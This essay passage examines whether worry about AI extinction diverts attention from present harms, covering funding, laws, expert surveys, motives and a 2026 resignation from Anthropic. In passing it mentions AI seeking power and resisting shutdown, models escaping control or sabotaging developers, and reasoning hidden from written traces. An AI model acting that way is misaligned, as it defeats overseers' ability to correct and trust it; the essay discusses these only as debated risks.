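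Some campaigners have the opposite complaint. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for advocacy groups, argue that warnings of extinction hardly move the public and have not produced sustained action. They report that concern about AI rises when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings of extinction draw little public attention away from present harms, and people who fear extinction may do better by talking about those harms.

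### Where the money and staff went

Funding for work on future risks has grown quickly. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 total, and that another funder, Macroscopic, plans to give $100 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about 86 percent of the roughly $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated in 2025 went to AI. One research group, FAR.AI, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had obtained commitments of over $30 million in 2025.

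Whether this money was diverted from present harms depends on what the donors would have done with it otherwise. Many of them came to AI through an interest in existential risk or global poverty, and might never have paid for research on biased software. AI safety may instead compete with malaria prevention for their money, though even there the evidence of diversion is weak. Manifund reports that in August 2026 Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation.

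Funders have not obviously withdrawn from work on present harms. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million in August 2023, five months after DAIR's statement on the pause letter. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects, and in October 2025 a similar group promised $500 million over five years.

Funding for present harms can grow even as its share of total funding shrinks. If funding for present harms rose from $100 million to $150 million while funding for future risks rose from $50 million to $300 million, the share for present harms would fall from two thirds to one third. Critics could fairly say that priorities had changed, but work on present harms would have gained $50 million. Promises and estimates from individual funders are not enough to tell whether the real totals follow this pattern.

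Within companies, both kinds of work have lost out to products. Microsoft disbanded its ethics and society team in early 2023, while hurrying to put OpenAI's models into its software. OpenAI disbanded its team on controlling superintelligence in May 2024, and one of the team's leaders complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

The British government provides a better example for the critics. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. An official body with money and expert staff had to choose, and it left out one of the critics' main concerns in favour of security threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, only some of which are existential. A survey of individuals can't detect this kind of choice about an agenda, though other British agencies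 could still work on bias.

### What lawmakers did

Swoboda and colleagues examined whether the laws and orders of 2023 and 2024 neglected present harms, and found that they mostly did not. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as harmful.

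The record since then is similar. In May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also gave websites a year to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a request. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have safeguards for children and people at risk of suicide. Both California laws took effect in January 2026.

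On the day he signed the chatbot law, Newsom vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. He objected that the bill was too broad and would burden businesses, much as he had objected to the catastrophic-risk bill a year earlier, though a critic could point out that the catastrophic-risk law passed and the workers' bill failed.

Opposition to regulation has been a more obvious obstacle to addressing present harms than fear of extinction has. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, ending its measures on both present and future risks. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Supporters of that order, which singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, did not argue that the state should have been working on superintelligence instead.

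It is impossible to tell from laws what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence may drop a hearing on benefits software, and no statute would record that. Time is most limited at single events, such as Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk were about dangers related to extinction, and one was about threats to democracy, rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues think that choice was reasonable for an international meeting, just as a climate summit might put global warming ahead of local air pollution, but people harmed by biased software in several countries might disagree.

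Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the evidence that this concern distracts from present harms is weak, but they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their effort cleaning training data, which someone worried about a takeover may consider nearly useless.

### The cost of dismissing a future risk

Concern about present harms can also divert attention from future risks. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) replied to the Nature editorial with the risk management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms follow this rule when they admit many patients with chest pain who turn out to be well, because sending home one patient who is having a heart attack is a much worse mistake.

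Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. Managers overruled them, the seals failed, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of such a disaster, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100.

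Price thinks Nature made a similar mistake when it dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering narratives". Some of the field's leading researchers had given those warnings, and the journal could not have been as certain that they were wrong as so large a danger requires.

Nordmann had already complained about this way of assigning the burden of proof. Bostrom and Toby Ord had suggested that people who oppose enhancing human intelligence may simply prefer things as they are, and should check themselves for this bias. Nordmann compared this to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. He thought people who want the public to prepare for a hypothetical future should produce the evidence.

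Price has the better answer for AI, because the burden should depend on how bad a mistake would be. But his rule covers only when to take a risk seriously, not how much attention it should get. He suggests, as a crude upper limit, that AI should be no more likely to threaten the species than a commercial flight is to have a serious accident, about one chance in ten million. Nobody could show that a new technology is that safe, since the chance of an error in the analysis would be larger. If every risk that failed this test deserved unlimited attention, present harms would never take priority. Price instead recommends that people work on both kinds of risk together.

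### Measures that help with both

Present harms may make a later catastrophe more likely, which is one reason to combine work on the two. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's AI systems can do this without becoming superintelligent, by worsening other dangers to humanity. For example, people who have learned from synthetic media to distrust everything may ignore a true warning about a pandemic. The paper proposes such mechanisms but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

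Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argue for discussing present harms alongside doomsday risk. Companies often hinder work on both by keeping the evidence to themselves. In 2016 defendants could not find out how software had scored them, and in 2026 METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic's speed. An auditor with a legal right to inspect a company could help in both cases.

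In 2023, DAIR's statement similarly called for companies to disclose their training data and the architecture of their models. Gebru and her co-authors wanted these disclosures so that companies could be held responsible for what their products do. But the same disclosures would also let safety researchers see whether a new model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, as GPT-6 Astra can.

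Incident reporting could also help address both present harms and future risks, if the law defines an incident broadly enough. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain dangerous events within 15 days, including some in which a model escapes control and injures someone. It does not cover a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match. With a broader system, officials could collect reports of both and look for common causes, such as staff who trusted a system's output without checking it. But they would also receive far more reports and could more easily miss a serious one.

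An auditor checking whether benefits software discriminates needs records of the people the software turned down. An auditor checking whether a model would sabotage its developer needs to test the model itself, which takes different skills and a lot of computing power. A government can give one agency the power to do both kinds of audit, but it still has to decide how many people to hire for each.

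## How each side explains the other: reputation, interests and unfamiliarity

People who call AI risk a distraction often have a theory about why others worry about it. Kate Crawford, for example, suggested that affluent white men fear superintelligence because they face few other threats. People who fear AI, in turn, say that sceptics are protecting their profession, funding or employer, or have never read the arguments.

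### A boundary around the science

Philosophers have long looked for a property that separates science from everything else. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn asked how scientists draw the line in practice. He found that in public statements they credit science with qualities chosen to exclude a rival activity, a habit he called "boundary-work". If the public accepts the boundary, scientists gain authority, jobs and money, and politicians interfere less with their research.

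Gieryn's main example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures in Victorian London. When Tyndall compared science with religion, he said science was practical and relied on observed facts. When he compared it with engineering, he said science was theoretical and worth pursuing even if it had no use. Tyndall emphasised whichever quality helped him at the time, but Gieryn doesn't think this was dishonest, because science is both practical and theoretical.

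AI has always been both an attempt to build a thinking machine and a branch of engineering that makes useful tools. Researchers can honestly stress the thinking machine when asking for money and the useful tools when asked about danger, as they do when they call worries about AI "science fiction". In 2009 the AAAI panel reported its scepticism about "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", although the statistician I. J. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965.

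Scientists who exclude a rival field out of self-interest may still be right to exclude it. In Edinburgh in the early nineteenth century, anatomists excluded phrenologists, who claimed to judge character from bumps on the skull. The anatomists had reputations and university posts to protect. They complained that phrenology was too vague to test and relied on popular opinion. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, answered that the experts had already made up their minds, and compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists were right that bumps on the skull don't reveal character, but the phrenologists' idea that different parts of the brain do different jobs later became part of ordinary science.

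AI researchers had a particular reason to guard their reputation. In 1966 an American committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government cut funding for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British Science Research Council that AI had achieved much less than its founders had promised, and the council cut its support. Another boom ended in the late 1980s. Researchers call these downturns "AI winters". After them, a scientist who talked about machines surpassing people could seem to be repeating the promises that had led to colleagues losing their jobs.

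In *Facing ai extinction*, a 2023 article for New Scientist, the AI researcher David Krueger writes that before 2012 he knew the arguments that AI might seek power and resist shutdown, but assumed that researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years among them, he concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. By his account, after several failed waves of hype, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction.

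Krueger's account is plausible and fits Bart Selman's recollection that his colleagues became more concerned once machine perception started to work. But it relies on Krueger's memory alone, and he already believed the danger was real. It also explains the scepticism of 2010 better than that of 2026, when AI researchers have little reason to fear for their funding.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

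Krueger also says AI researchers are often ignorant of the arguments about extinction. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this with a survey. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

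| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
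| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

If 77 percent of respondents thought researchers should be concerned and 42 percent thought AGI was too distant to worry about, at least 19 percent thought both, though the two views seem to conflict. These respondents may have had catastrophes other than AGI in mind, or thought that only specialists needed to worry.

Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the name for the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same instrumental goals. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it, but his own figures imply that it was at least 37 percent.)

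Some respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence" but accepted something like the idea. They must have made up at least 14 percent of the sample, since 51 percent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge.

People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research. It is just as possible that opinion affects familiarity, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

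The safety researchers could also produce much of the correlation by themselves. In a hypothetical sample of 100 respondents, 10 are safety researchers, who all know the term and don't think the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 10 know the term, and half think the risks are overstated, at the same rate among those who know the term and those who don't. Across the whole sample, 25 percent of those who know the term call the risks overstated (5 of 20), compared with 50 percent of those who don't (40 of 80). Knowing the term seems to halve scepticism, although it has no effect on anyone in this example. Most of Field's safety researchers came from an AI safety fellowship, where they would be expected to know the vocabulary and to worry about the risks.

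To test whether warnings change opinions, part of the survey randomly assigned each person to read either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any of the warnings had an effect. This is some evidence against the view that sceptics just need to hear the argument. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, which is too few to detect a modest change, and a few minutes' reading does not make someone familiar with a subject.

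The survey also can't show what AI experts in general believe, because its response rate was about 10 percent and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. If unfamiliarity discredits an opinion, it should count against both sides, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others.

### Who gains from fear

Sceptics more often accuse the worried of having something to gain. In October 2023 Andrew Ng told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were encouraging fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can use and modify. He feared that the alarm would lead to licensing rules that would crush innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). A $10 million licence, for example,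 would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business.

Geoffrey Hinton replied that he was evidence against this "conspiracy theory", because he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His departure is good evidence that he meant what he said. It doesn't show what Google or any other company was doing, because a company can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company by then, answered that the danger came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". If so, a law could exempt small companies.

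The companies' lobbying supports Ng less than one might expect. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill on catastrophic risk that California's governor vetoed in 2024, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction in 2023. Their opposition doesn't refute Ng, because the bill applied only to the most expensive models, so companies that wanted to burden smaller rivals with safety rules had no reason to favour it. But it shows that a company whose leaders warn about extinction may still resist a law meant to reduce that risk.

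Other critics describe a broader strategy. Kayser-Bril begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies now do the reverse by talking up future risks, whereas the cigarette companies sowed doubt about present ones. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* similarly describes the political effects of stories about superintelligence as "very intentional". To support a claim about intention, critics need evidence of what people planned, such as the record of the Plaza meeting, and not just evidence that a company benefits from a fear.

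Some explanations don't involve money. Schneier on Security (2023) uses the historian David C. Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that people would rather have than the real ones. Grba attributes speculation about AI to vague theory, opportunism and the worldviews of those who speculate. His explanation covers the industry's promises as well as its warnings.

### Who gains from doubt

The accusation against sceptics also draws on the history of the tobacco industry. In a paper he published alone in 2021, before cataloguing sceptical views with Ambartsoumean, Yampolskiy adopted a distinction made by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks. Intellectual scepticism aims at better understanding, while politicised scepticism has some other aim, such as preventing regulation. Cigarette makers only had to create enough doubt to delay a law, and oil companies later used the same method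 against climate science.

AI companies have a similar motive, since a law that slowed them down could cost them a great deal of money. They could quote academics who sincerely doubt the risk instead of inventing doubts themselves. But in 2018 there was little sign of an organised campaign, and the sceptics mostly argued in journals and magazines. Political spending has grown since then. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group that launched with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI laws. A donor can oppose such laws without denying that AI is dangerous, so this spending is better evidence that donors have an interest in the outcome than that they are promoting scepticism for political ends.

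The comparison with tobacco, which casts AI sceptics as deniers, also treats the question in dispute as settled. By the mid-1950s scientists had compared the health of large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, and the companies were disputing those results. Nobody can make a similar comparison between worlds that built superintelligence and worlds that did not.

Yampolskiy attributes scepticism about AI risk to many causes besides money. Some sceptics, he says, know nothing about AI, and others have never read the literature on its risks or have met only weak versions of the arguments. Many are optimists by temperament. Researchers may have what he calls "Terminator-aversion" and associate every mention of risk with Hollywood. Others want to keep the subject quiet because it might bring regulation or another AI winter. He recalls that some senior researchers voiced concern about funding after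 a paper came out on how somebody might build a malevolent AI.

Most of these causes probably apply to somebody, but the list lets Yampolskiy dismiss almost anyone. He discounts people outside AI because they are not experts, and most AI researchers because their expertise is in the wrong area, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. That leaves AI safety researchers, and few people choose that career unless they already think AI is dangerous. Yampolskiy adds that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced, so by his standard any sceptic who has read it either did not study it properly or isn't sharp.

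### How much a motive should count

People's motives matter when they ask to be believed. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and then hears an expert warn that it is. How much the warning should change that estimate depends on whether the expert would have given it even if AI were not seriously dangerous. This table applies Bayes' rule to invented percentages.

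| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is serious | Chance of warning if it isn't | New estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with nothing at stake | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| An expert who profits from fear | 90% | 75% | 12% |
| An expert who loses money by warning | 30% | 5% | 40% |

A company's promise that its product is safe is likewise weak evidence, because the company would make it whether or not the product was safe. A warning from someone who loses by giving it deserves more attention than one from a neutral expert.

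A listener can check an argument without trusting the speaker. Stuart Russell's argument about the coffee robot would be just as strong if a rival of LeCun's employer had paid him to make it, and Zador's reply that killing people is a risky way to get coffee would be no weaker if Facebook had paid for it. A speaker's motive can't make a premise false, though it can be a reason to check the premises more carefully.

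People sometimes explain why their opponents hold a view instead of arguing against it. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, does so openly in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He says the question is not whether the people who warn about AI are right, "since they are not", but why they say it. His explanations are the memory of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democratic institutions, and competition for attention. They may all be correct, but his only evidence that the warnings are false is a list of earlier predictions that failed, such as famine and overpopulation. In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis criticized this habit as "Bulverism", named after an imaginary man who decides as a child that he need not refute an opponent if he can explain how the opponent became so silly.

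### The warnings from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 tested the view that such warnings are marketing. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030, and that this was "not a marketing stunt".

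Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the risk from present models was low. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon said the same on CNN. Both were worried about later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

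The timing gave people an obvious reason to be suspicious. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares, at a price that could value it at $2 trillion, and that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". An investor might find a dangerous product more impressive than a harmless one. Parts of Coxon's thread, such as his prediction of systems that can "revolutionize any field overnight", could appear in an advertisement.

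But Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares, as Mills (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* explains that he had been at the company for four months and would have had to stay for six to keep any of them. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports that he still owns shares in OpenAI. Yet he accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly and suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, which would probably lower the value of those shares. He belongs in the last row of the table.

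Hubinger's case is less clear because he still works at Anthropic. The number he gave may have made the company's technology sound powerful, but a marketing department would be unlikely to announce, just before a share sale, that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build.

Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers tone down their fears for the press and express them more strongly in private. If the warnings were only marketing, we would expect the opposite. Outsiders have to take his word for these conversations, though his colleague Samuel Marks partly supported him. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes a post in which Marks wrote that more senior employees of AI companies are generally more concerned.

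Critics often ask why people who believe AI is dangerous continue to build it. Marks cited commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible companies would otherwise get there first. Krueger had described a similar temptation in 2023, saying that many people might use a system with a 99 percent chance of making them rich and powerful, even if it had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People can therefore believe in the danger and still add to it. Coxon criticised part of this reasoning, saying that companies exaggerate fears of China or a rival to justify going faster.

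The resignation is strong evidence that at least some of these people are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks worked for the same company, which former OpenAI employees founded to build AI more safely. It attracts people who already worry, and they then spend their days with others who do. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity". Because the three have absorbed the same view, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses would be. Marks's remark about senior staff has two possible explanations: they may know more about the technology, or they may have joined early because they were more frightened than most.

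Coxon's evidence about Anthropic's conduct was milder than his conclusion. He had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared it would under pressure. His forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030 depends on arguments about recursive self-improvement and alignment. Giving up his shares did not strengthen those arguments, which outsiders can examine for themselves.

### Officials and the public

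Politicians have also tried to settle the question without examining it. At a White House press conference in 2023, a reporter asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth. Krueger recalls that the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not help laughing. Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

Some officials in the following administration said events had refuted the warnings. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the predicted rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, had not happened, and that several companies' models were performing about equally well. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI had effectively been proven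 wrong.

Sacks gave a reason that people can check, which is better than ridicule. His evidence counted against the prediction that one company would race ahead by 2025. It was weak evidence about later years, and METR has since found signs that AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It was even weaker evidence about control. Several companies with equally good models may be harder to restrain than one company with a long lead, because each is afraid of falling behind, a pressure that Coxon and Marks describe. Officials have interests too, since an administration that wants American companies to build quickly would like to hear that the danger has passed.

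The public has taken the danger more seriously than Jean-Pierre's laughter might suggest, but the figures depend on the question. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 46 percent of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. The following month, Reuters and Ipsos found that 61 percent thought AI posed risks to humanity, while 22 percent disagreed. "Risks to humanity" can include unemployment or war, which may explain the higher figure. Neither figure measures how likely people thought extinction was, and someone who thinks the chance is 1 percent can reasonably be concerned.

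Both polls are more than three years old and predate the incidents and warnings of 2026. Coxon's announcement drew more than 110 million views on X within days, but a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, and many viewers may have disagreed with him. Axios reports that Americans were already turning against AI because of jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

Axios also suggests that researchers and the public interpret the same number differently. Inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be a way of expressing great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The researchers are right that such a figure is not a measurement, but passengers would have no more reason to board if Boeing's head of safety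 explained that the figure was a guess because nobody understood the new aircraft well enough to do better.
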